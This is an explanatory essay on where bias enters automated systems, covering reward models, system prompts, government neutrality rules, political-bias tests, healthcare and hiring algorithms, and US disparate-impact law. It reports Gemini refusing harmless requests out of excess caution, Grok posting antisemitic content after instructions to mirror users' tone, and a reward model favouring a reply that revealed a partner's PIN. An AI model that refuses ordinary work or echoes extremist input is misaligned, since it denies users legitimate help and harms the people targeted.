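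Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as a rater's income. They proved that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. The theorem assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, so neither a shortage of data nor an inflexible model explains the result.

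With more than two replies, the Borda count need not favour the majority's first choice. If 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B gets the highest Borda count even though most raters prefer A.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to A by | | 40% | 40% |
| Preferred to B by | 60% | | 0% |
| Preferred to C by | 60% | 100% | |
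| Average (Borda count) | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If raters compare each pair equally often, B gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to both of the others. A would have received a higher reward than B if the developer had never shown raters reply C. A also gets the highest reward if the developer records only the majority's verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers do this, and that it amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each reply wins. All three procedures use the same raters' opinions, so the choice between them is part of the specification, even though engineers may regard it as a technical detail.

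Each rule has advantages. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours compromise replies that few people strongly dislike, though critics object that it can reward blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight than averaging benefits would. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but it might also protect everyone else from a small group of fanatics.

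Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even when each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But the standard fit does put replies in the right order if raters differ only through random noise that affects every reply in the same way. The method therefore works well when raters disagree because of carelessness, but can fail when they disagree because of their circumstances or values.

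### What real reward models favour

Measurements of reward models show differences between groups, but the source of those differences is hard to identify. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, into African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but when the prompt and replies were in the dialect, it scored a reply that gave out a PIN higher.

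The models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English. The results for text written by people were less clear, and slightly more models favoured the dialect than favoured mainstream English. Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the ratings used to train such models and suggest that this partly explains the loss of accuracy, which would make that loss a case of data bias. The preference for replies in mainstream English is harder to classify. Raters may have shared it, and some speakers of the dialect may too. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

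Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models and found no consistent penalty for African American English. On average, the models gave higher scores to standard English on problems about algorithms and to African American English on logic and planning, but all the effects were small. One company's model gave higher scores to the other dialect after a further round of training. Elle also found differences between the dialects at each of the other stages of building a language model, from splitting text into pieces to producing answers. But Elle did not train any models, so could not identify the stage at which the disparity enters.

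Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of that starting model by comparing reward models trained on identical ratings but built from two different families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The original language models already differed in the same way before any ratings were added. Two developers could therefore use the same guidelines and the same raters and still end up with reward models that have different values. By the replacement test, this difference does not come from the ratings.

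It is unclear how much of a given model's slant comes from this source. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys and found that they tended to match the same groups best. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education, and adding instructions to the prompt did not correct the imbalance. The models might agree because their raters were similar or because the models had learned from similar text, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The choice of raters does have some effect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's behaviour changed with the raters' demographic make-up, the rating scale and how disagreements were handled.

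### Written rules and system prompts

The effect of a written instruction is easier to test, because a developer can change one sentence without changing the model. The political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-wing slant in some of the most popular language models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. An instruction can also mask a slant that a model learned in training, so this result does not show that an instruction caused the original slant.

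Two companies have traced embarrassing behaviour to their own attempts to steer a model. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from creating images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images were inaccurate or offensive. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he explained that Google had tried to make the pictures include many kinds of people, but had not allowed for requests where such variety would plainly be wrong. For example, a picture of a historical army whose soldiers were all of one race should not show soldiers of several races.

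Google's design specification left out exceptions that its ideal specification contained. Gemini also refused harmless requests because it had become more cautious than Google intended, which looks more like training failing to produce what the designers asked for. Google attributed the errors to "tuning", which can mean extra training as well as written instructions, so its account does not establish that a particular written instruction caused them.

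The evidence about wording is better for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that feeds text to the model. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that the update was active for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and required it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. A model that followed this instruction well would answer an extremist post with an extremist reply.

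The timing supports xAI's explanation, but the company had made other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had just revised Grok's system prompt to include instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views if they were substantiated. Musk had also announced a significant improvement to Grok on July 4. PolitiFact attributed the posts to both Grok's training material and its instructions. The instructions that xAI blamed did not mention Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have taken that content from the posts it read or the text it had learned from. Separating these causes would require giving the same instructions to a model trained on different text.

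Written rules can also reflect the views of people outside the company, not just its staff. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up a model's principles through public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests of skills such as mathematics. Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of principles is still a way of combining people's preferences, and that someone has to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

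### Governments that specify content or neutrality

Governments have begun to write parts of the specification. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, religion and other traits when designing algorithms and selecting training data. A chatbot that refuses to criticise the political system may therefore be following its specification. Someone who calls it biased is objecting to the rule, and more varied training text would not address that objection.

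In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which regulates the language models that US agencies buy. That December, the director of the White House budget office set out how to apply it in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

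Because of the word "intentionally", this last rule covers only instructions and other deliberate choices. An unintended slant from the ratings or the original text would not break it, though it might still breach the general requirement of neutrality. Because the rule makes an exception for visible judgments, it is also partly a disclosure rule. Agencies may ask for a model's system prompts and the results of the seller's own bias tests, and they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the guidance as relatively limited, since it bans no particular model and mainly requires sellers to provide information. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

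Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles. The memorandum exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers have published their own definitions of neutrality and ways to test for it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

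- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed political bias. That figure counts all replies, most of which are not about politics, so it is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

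A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposing sides, for example by asking for an argument for Democratic health policy and another for Republican health policy. A model gets a lower score for even-handedness if it answers one side much more thoroughly than the other. The test separately records how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

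| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Llama 4 was far behind Grok 4 on this measure but only 3 points behind in acknowledging opposing views. The measures differ because a model that writes equally one-sided essays for both parties counts as perfectly even-handed, even if it never mentions a counterargument.

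Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic also tested some models with their system prompts and others, including GPT-5, without them, so the scores cannot show whether a difference between two companies' models comes from their instructions or their training.

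A more basic objection is that any definition of neutrality is a value choice. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, and Anthropic concentrated on American politics and gave every pair of requests equal weight. Such tests give little attention to views that neither party holds, and the political middle in the United States may not be the middle elsewhere. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* makes a similar complaint about the US government's executive order, whose definition of bias points to the government's own position on contested subjects such as diversity programmes. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

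The companies also train their models to meet the standards they test them against. Anthropic, for example, has rewarded Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A high score therefore shows that a model meets its developer's specification, but not whether that specification is fair.

The objection is correct, but some definitions are still better than others. Anthropic argues for even-handedness because a model that argues better for one side, or refuses to engage with the other, fails to respect users' independence. People of any party can accept that reason on questions of values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. It is much weaker when the evidence clearly favours one side, because making an equally persuasive case for each would then mislead people. The US memorandum calls for both truth and neutrality, so a developer who follows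 it still has to decide which political disputes the evidence has settled.

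## How the repair depends on where the bias lies

If a few sentences in Grok's instructions caused its antisemitic posts, as xAI said, the company could repair the chatbot by deleting those sentences. Retraining it on better text would have cost far more and left the instructions in place. Likewise, a repair to a system that scores people works only if it changes whatever causes the unequal outcome.

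| Where the fault lies | Repairs that can work | A repair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct the records, or collect more about the group they leave out | A new target, because the model still sees too few members of that group |
| Pipeline | Retrain, retune, or use another type of model | More records, because a model too simple for both groups stays too simple |
| Specification | Choose a new target, add a constraint, or change the goal | More records or a better model, because both only predict the same target more accurately |

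More data can be useless, as it would be for the imaginary clinic that gave its 20 places to the most expensive patients. Suppose the clinic collects bills for 4,000 more people like its first 40 patients. Severely ill patients still cost $10,000 in group 1 and $6,000 in group 2, and moderately ill patients in group 1 still cost $7,000. The model makes the same predictions, and group 1 still gets every place. A more sophisticated model would not help either, because the predictions were already accurate to the dollar.

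Speech recognition is different because everyone agrees on the target, what the speaker said. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which leading programs made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white ones, probably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. The obvious repair is to add more recordings of Black speakers, though the data need not match the population exactly. Developers may want extra data from a group with unusual patterns, but if groups are alike, they can save money by collecting from whichever is cheapest to reach.

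Repairs to the pipeline can be equally specific. In their survey of fairness research, Black and colleagues describe translation software that did worse in languages with long words. Splitting words into smaller pieces narrowed the gap. They also cite experiments in which engineers made models fairer, with no loss of accuracy, by adjusting the settings that control training. In other experiments, larger data sets did not always reduce differences in selection or error rates between groups.

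### The manufacturer's trial of a new label

The strongest evidence for changing the target comes from the company whose software ranked hospital patients by predicted cost. After Obermeyer and colleagues told the company about their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital study, and found the same problem. The bias was therefore not limited to one hospital. The company tested the existing model without retraining it on more records, but it had originally trained the model on national data, so a shortage of records was unlikely to be the cause.

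The company and the researchers then replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the same sample, inputs and training process, and still excluded race. The excess of active chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Since only the label changed, the improvement must have come from the new specification. They did not need a special technique for removing the influence of race.

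The trial measured scores but did not track what happened to patients after a hospital used them. The new index also did not remove the whole excess, perhaps because it still included cost. Even so, few proposed remedies for algorithmic bias have been tested on this scale, using a company's own data and changing so little else.

The hospital data give a better idea of the drawbacks of using a new label. About 1.3% of the hospital's patients were in the care programme, and the researchers simulated filling the same number of places in two other ways.

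| How patients get places | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Choosing patients by predicted health instead of predicted cost would select a group that accounts for 62% more of the illness but a third less of the spending. A hospital that runs the programme to improve care should accept this trade-off. An insurer that wants to predict next year's bills should keep a cost model for that purpose, and it can have a health model as well.

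Making the label also takes work. Insurance claims already contain costs, but someone who understands medicine has to decide what counts as poor health, find it in the records and test several versions of the label. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that companies already invest heavily in this kind of work to predict consumer behavior.

### How a new proxy can fail

A measure of health can still be a bad proxy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used national survey data that included each person's blood test results and whether they had ever been diagnosed with diabetes. They trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, weight for height, and race or ethnicity. The model underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. One likely reason is that people who see a doctor less often, as Black patients tend to, have fewer chances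 to be diagnosed.

The researchers fixed the label by counting anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test as having diabetes. They could do this because the survey had tested everyone, whereas an ordinary hospital has test results mainly for people who came in. Counting chronic conditions is much better than counting costs, but the diabetes result strengthens the worry that it still misses illness in people who get less care.

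A proxy can also deteriorate once people know it matters, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a proposal to allocate donated kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

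Something similar could happen to a count of chronic conditions. Doctors who want a place for a patient would have a reason to record every minor complaint, and patients with attentive doctors would benefit most. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that officials sometimes manipulate a system's inputs because they want a just result. A hospital that changes its target therefore needs to keep checking the new target against independent evidence, such as blood tests.

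### Searching among defensible targets

When no target is clearly right, an organisation can combine several. Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a way to find out how much the combination matters, which they call *multi-target multiplicity*. They first train a separate model $\hat y^{(k)}$ for each of $K$ targets and put the predictions on a common scale. A patient's score is then a weighted average:

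$$s_\alpha(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\hat y^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = 1$$

The patients with the highest scores get the available places. Putting all the weight on one target is the same as using that target alone.

Trying each target separately does not show every result that combining them can produce. Suppose young patients score 1 on one target and 0 on another, old patients score 0 and 1, and middle-aged patients score 0.7 on both. Each target alone puts the middle-aged second. If the targets are weighted equally, the middle-aged score 0.7 and everyone else 0.5, so the middle-aged come first. Watson-Daniels and colleagues built an artificial data set with this kind of pattern and found that a combination could select more of a group than either target could alone.

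They search for the extremes with a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each member of a group has a variable that is 1 if they get a place and 0 if they don't. The program finds the weights that give the group the most or the fewest places, with the total number of places fixed.

The search on the artificial version of the hospital records used total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as targets. Models that each predicted one target differed by more than 10 percentage points in the Black share of the 3% of patients with the highest scores, but by less than 5 points in the share of costs or illness they captured. The combination with the highest Black share put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and none on avoidable cost, so predicting chronic conditions alone was probably already close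 to the top of the range.

The researchers also counted how many decisions depended on the choice. Changing the weights on the three targets could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Swapping one nearly optimal model of a single target for another could change the decision for just over 2% when the target was total cost and just over 1% when the target was chronic conditions. Allowing less accurate models raised these figures only up to a point. According to the paper's formulas, the single-target figures are shares of the selected patients, while the 5% is a share of all patients, so the real difference may be larger.

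This comparison concerns individuals, not the shares of different groups, and it comes from linear models of artificial records with only three targets. It still supports the claim that an organisation looking for a fairer system should examine its target before trying hundreds of models for that target.

Some decisions don't depend on the weights. If the programme takes the top 10% of patients, more than half of the places go to the same patients under every combination of weights. A hospital can defend those places without deciding which target is best, and can focus its discussions on the rest.

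The search does not show which weights to choose. A hospital might have a medical reason to put 95% of the weight on chronic conditions, because its programme exists to manage them. If it chose the same weights only because they selected the most Black patients, it would have adopted a goal about each racial group's share of the patients selected, and would have to defend that goal.

### Constraints on an unchanged objective

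A fairness constraint keeps the target and restricts the results. If the imaginary clinic still ranks patients by cost but must give each group 10 places, the severely ill patients in both groups get in. The clinic gets the same result as it would by ranking on severity, without having to measure severity.

Giving each group an equal number of places works so well only because the groups are equally ill. If 5 of the 20 patients in group 1 and 15 of the 20 in group 2 were severely ill, an equal split would mean admitting 5 moderately ill patients from group 1 and turning away 5 severely ill patients from group 2. Ranking patients by severity would give the right result in both cases.

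Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that common constraints can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. They estimated the risk of diabetes, diagnosed or not, for 18,000 adults in the national survey. Screening has drawbacks, such as time off work, and earlier research suggested that it benefits a typical patient whose risk is above 1.5%. The table compares screening everyone above that threshold with two policies that impose equality.

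| Policy | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone likely to benefit | 1.5% | 1.5% | Screens 76% of white and 93% of Asian patients; misses 1.7% and under 0.1% of those with diabetes |
| Screen the same share of each group | About 1% | About 2.5% | Screens about 85% of each group |
| Miss the same share of diabetes cases | 0.9% | 2.5% | Misses 0.7% of cases in each group |

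Under either form of equality, an Asian patient with a 2% risk loses a test that would probably be worthwhile, while a white patient with a 1.2% risk gets one that probably is not. Leaving race out of the model has a similar effect. A 30-year-old Asian patient of fairly low weight might get an estimate of 1.15%, though the real rate among such patients is close to 2%. Without race as an input, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they should have, and about 9% of white patients would get one they don't need.

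The argument is convincing for diabetes testing. The target is sound and there are enough tests for everyone, so denying one to an Asian patient helps nobody. There is no biased specification to repair. The example is much weaker evidence about constraints on a system whose target is faulty or one that distributes something scarce.

Some people also value these rules for reasons other than health. They may think it wrong to decide anything about a person because of race, or fear that medical formulas that include race encourage belief in inherent racial differences. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that these positions are defensible and that the benefits of leaving race out sometimes outweigh the harms, but they want anyone who imposes such a constraint to state what harm it does to patients.

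Their own example of free rides to court gives a better argument for constraints. In the United States, people who miss a court date can be jailed, and many miss it because they lack transport. The researchers simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white defendants and $10,000 to spend on rides. As in Boston, Black residents tended to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710.

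The constraint results in 20 fewer appearances, a drop of less than 3%. When the researchers asked 144 Americans to choose among five possible allocations, only 19% chose the one with the most appearances. The even split was the most popular, and many people wanted Black residents to get more than half. These respondents saw racial balance as part of the programme's goal, and a constraint is a straightforward way to write that into the specification.

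A constraint can also be useful when the system's owner won't give up the objective. Meta, for example, narrowed differences in who saw housing advertisements without changing what its delivery system was designed to maximise. But a constraint is a poor substitute for a better target when one is available. In the tax study, constraining detection rates cut revenue sharply, whereas changing the target raised revenue and moved more audits towards the rich.

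Black and colleagues cite evidence that when labels are biased, enforcing a fairness criterion can make a model less fair by that same criterion. An engineer who equalises error rates measured against faulty labels leaves the true error rates unequal, and may widen the gap between groups.

Narayanan goes further, saying that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. That is good advice when an unequal error rate is a symptom of another problem, but it seems too strong for the court rides, where the people polled cared about the distribution itself.

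### Finding the cause before choosing the repair

Black and colleagues recommend a *pipeline-aware* approach, using "pipeline" broadly to include the choice of target. A team that finds an unfair result lists the choices that might have caused it, from the decision to build a model through to how staff use it. The team then changes the likely causes and retests the system until the result is acceptable. Adding a fairness constraint at the end, without looking for the cause, can hide the problem.

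Few tools exist to help with this. The researchers collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found that only about 300 studied a specific source of unfairness in building or using a system. Most of those concerned the modelling stage, especially ways to change the loss function or adjust a model's predictions. Much less work covered choosing the problem or monitoring systems in use, and little covered how choices at different stages interact.

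Even people with technical training struggle to match causes to repairs. One of the researchers gave 37 graduate students, all with some background in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on the subject and then half an hour to analyse a case in small teams. One team studied child-welfare software and suggested that it harmed Black families because it recorded race only as White, Black or Other. That would not explain why Black families in particular did worse. As a repair, the team proposed choosing the training records at random. Other teams blamed "biased data" and asked for more comprehensive data. The exercise was short and the students could not run any tests, so it shows only what people guess at first, but first guesses often determine where a company spends its money.

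Looking for the source of bias in only one place can delay the repair, as the search for a fairer version of Upstart's lending model shows. The investigators examined only the model's inputs, and they took so long that Upstart had updated the model before they finished. Black and colleagues think that with better tools for locating the cause, the investigators could have found an acceptable alternative sooner, which is plausible but untested.

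They also propose "pipeline cards", on which developers record each choice they make and why. A card could help a later investigator discover, for instance, that a hospital chose cost because the data were convenient, but it can't make anyone choose differently.

### Whether to build a predictor at all

Wang and colleagues believe that many systems have faults that redesign cannot remove. They criticise *predictive optimization*, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. The clinic's model fits this definition, but software that applies hand-written rules for welfare benefits does not.

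They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with especially serious consequences. These included COMPAS, Upstart's model and a medical risk tool from the company Optum. They checked each for seven problems:

- Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target differs from what people care about.
- The training data differ from the people the system will judge.
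- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Performance differs between groups in ways that algorithms cannot fix.
- People cannot effectively challenge decisions.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found concrete or partial evidence of every problem in every system. They say critics currently have to prove harm each time. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for developers to answer.

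The result of 56 out of 56 is weaker than it sounds. Partial evidence can mean a study of a similar product, or the researchers' own reasoning about why a problem should arise. The researchers also drew their objections from past controversies, so it is less surprising that those objections apply to controversial systems. Shifting the burden of proof is still reasonable when the stakes are high, because developers have data that outsiders usually lack.

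Even a hospital that measures illness perfectly faces a serious gap between predicting who is sick and deciding who should get extra care. Hospitals generally assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from a care programme, but the programme may be unable to help some of them. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out but not know that the student is moving to another city and that extra tutoring would therefore be wasted. To predict who will benefit, an organisation needs experiments or assumptions about cause and effect, and it may have to wait years for the results.

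Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including partial lotteries, which draw at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the imaginary clinic, a lottery among all 40 patients would on average give each group 10 places and reach 10 of the 20 severely ill patients. That is as many as ranking by cost reaches, and the lottery treats the groups equally.

In the real hospital, however, a random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for patients selected by the model that predicted cost and 14.8% for those selected by the model that predicted health. Abandoning prediction would leave many more seriously ill people without help, so changing the label is the better repair.

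A lottery is more attractive where predictions are poor. Wang and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the company Epic sold to hundreds of hospitals. Epic claimed that the tool could rank a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time. An independent study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

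Narayanan makes a related criticism of hiring software. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to a candidate's video, one product gave the candidate a much higher score. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. A program that scored people at random would pass many bias audits, because its scores would be distributed equally across groups. In Narayanan's view, if such software mainly distracts employers from a hiring process that doesn't work, making the software fair does not fix that process.

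Rules that use broad categories are another alternative. Narayanan thinks the United States did well to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines this way, because the policy accommodated several values. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that categories can be crude and favour well-organised groups.

An organisation can sometimes make ranking less important by offering more places. If a model that predicted severity cost the clinic as much as 20 extra places, the clinic could buy those places instead and admit all 40 patients without ranking them. Narayanan cites theoretical work by Juan Carlos Perdomo, which found that under certain conditions widening access does more good than improving predictions. This depends on what a place costs, and intensive nursing for everyone in a large hospital system would cost far more than any model.

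### Who chooses the new target

Changing the hospital software's label was relatively uncontroversial because the company and its critics could agree that sicker patients should come first. In other cases, people disagree about the goal itself. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain areas, and journalists found that those areas included over double the share of white residents that they did of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust but doubts that scholars can work out how much of the gap Amazon ought to close, and sees that as a question for democratic politics.

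In practice, managers at a private company will decide what its system is meant to do unless a law or public pressure stops them. Public agencies have less excuse for leaving such decisions to whoever builds the model. Engineers have no authority to decide who deserves a benefit, and they may choose whatever is easiest to predict. Narayanan argues, for example, that organ transplant algorithms now give priority to the total benefit from the available organs over other moral considerations, and that this shift happened with little public debate.

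Asking officials or the public to state their goals first may not work. Narayanan draws on a 1959 article by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract. They discover what they prefer by comparing specific policies. The poll about rides to court followed this approach by showing people the consequences of each allocation. A hospital searching over targets could do the same by showing patients and doctors how many sick people each combination would reach, what it would cost, and who would lose a place.

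The hospital would still have to decide whom to ask. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues designed their sample of 144 people to resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and treat the answers as only one input to a decision. Most Americans will never need a free ride to court, but a simple count of preferences gives each of them as much say as someone who might go to jail for missing a hearing.

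## Legal duties and responsibility for a chosen objective

Few laws specify what a company's software should predict. Anti-discrimination law comes closest, because it can require an organisation to justify a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group. How strong the justification must be varies by country and is now in dispute in the United States.

### One hiring decision under American law

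Suppose 200 Black and 200 white people apply for 100 jobs sorting parcels. The company uses its staff records to train a model that predicts how often each applicant would be late, and hires the 100 with the lowest predictions. The records are correct and the model is accurate. Black applicants live further from the depot on average, so the company hires 70 white applicants and 30 Black ones.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Rejected applicants can bring two kinds of claim. For *disparate treatment*, they must show that the company treated them worse because of their race. They would have a strong case if managers had picked lateness to keep Black people out, or if the model used race as an input, even if race made its predictions more accurate. The company could not defend such treatment as a business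 necessity. The claim fails if nobody at the company considered race.

A claim of *disparate impact* does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, although neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress accepted the doctrine when it amended Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, sets out the three steps of a claim in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

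First, the applicants must identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. Pointing to a mostly white workforce would not be enough. The company hired 35% of the white applicants and 15% of the Black applicants, so the rate for Black applicants was 43% of the rate for white applicants. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The practice here is ranking people by predicted lateness, and the applicants could prove its effect by retraining the model on another target and showing that the gap shrinks.

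Second, the company must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The model's accuracy shows that the company hires punctual people, but not that punctuality matters for sorting parcels. It matters a lot if a shift cannot start until everyone has arrived, and much less if people sort at their own pace. American regulators had a rule about target variables decades before employers used machine learning to hire. The Uniform Guidelines let an employer validate a test against lateness without a full analysis of the job, but only if the employer can show that lateness is important in that workplace.

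Third, the applicants can still win if the company refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory alternative*, an equally effective practice that has less impact. Suppose the company could instead predict how many parcels each applicant would sort correctly.

| Target | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Parcels sorted per worker per shift | Late arrivals per worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
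| Lateness | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Parcels sorted | 55 | 45 | 1,040 | 5 |

If the company's purpose is to get parcels sorted, the second target is better for everyone except the people it no longer selects, and the company will struggle to explain why it refused to adopt it. If its purpose is to have punctual staff, the second target is worse and the applicants lose at this step. The less discriminatory alternative test is therefore good at exposing a target that misses the employer's goal, but weak against a goal that itself excludes people. A court can reject the goal only at the second step, by refusing to accept that the business needs it.

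An employer that changes its target may also face a claim from applicants who did better under the old one. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test, before anyone takes it. The parcel company would therefore be wise to compare targets before it ranks the 400 applicants.

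### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional because it pushed employers to make race-based decisions. In the office's view, disparate impact may be used only to identify practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

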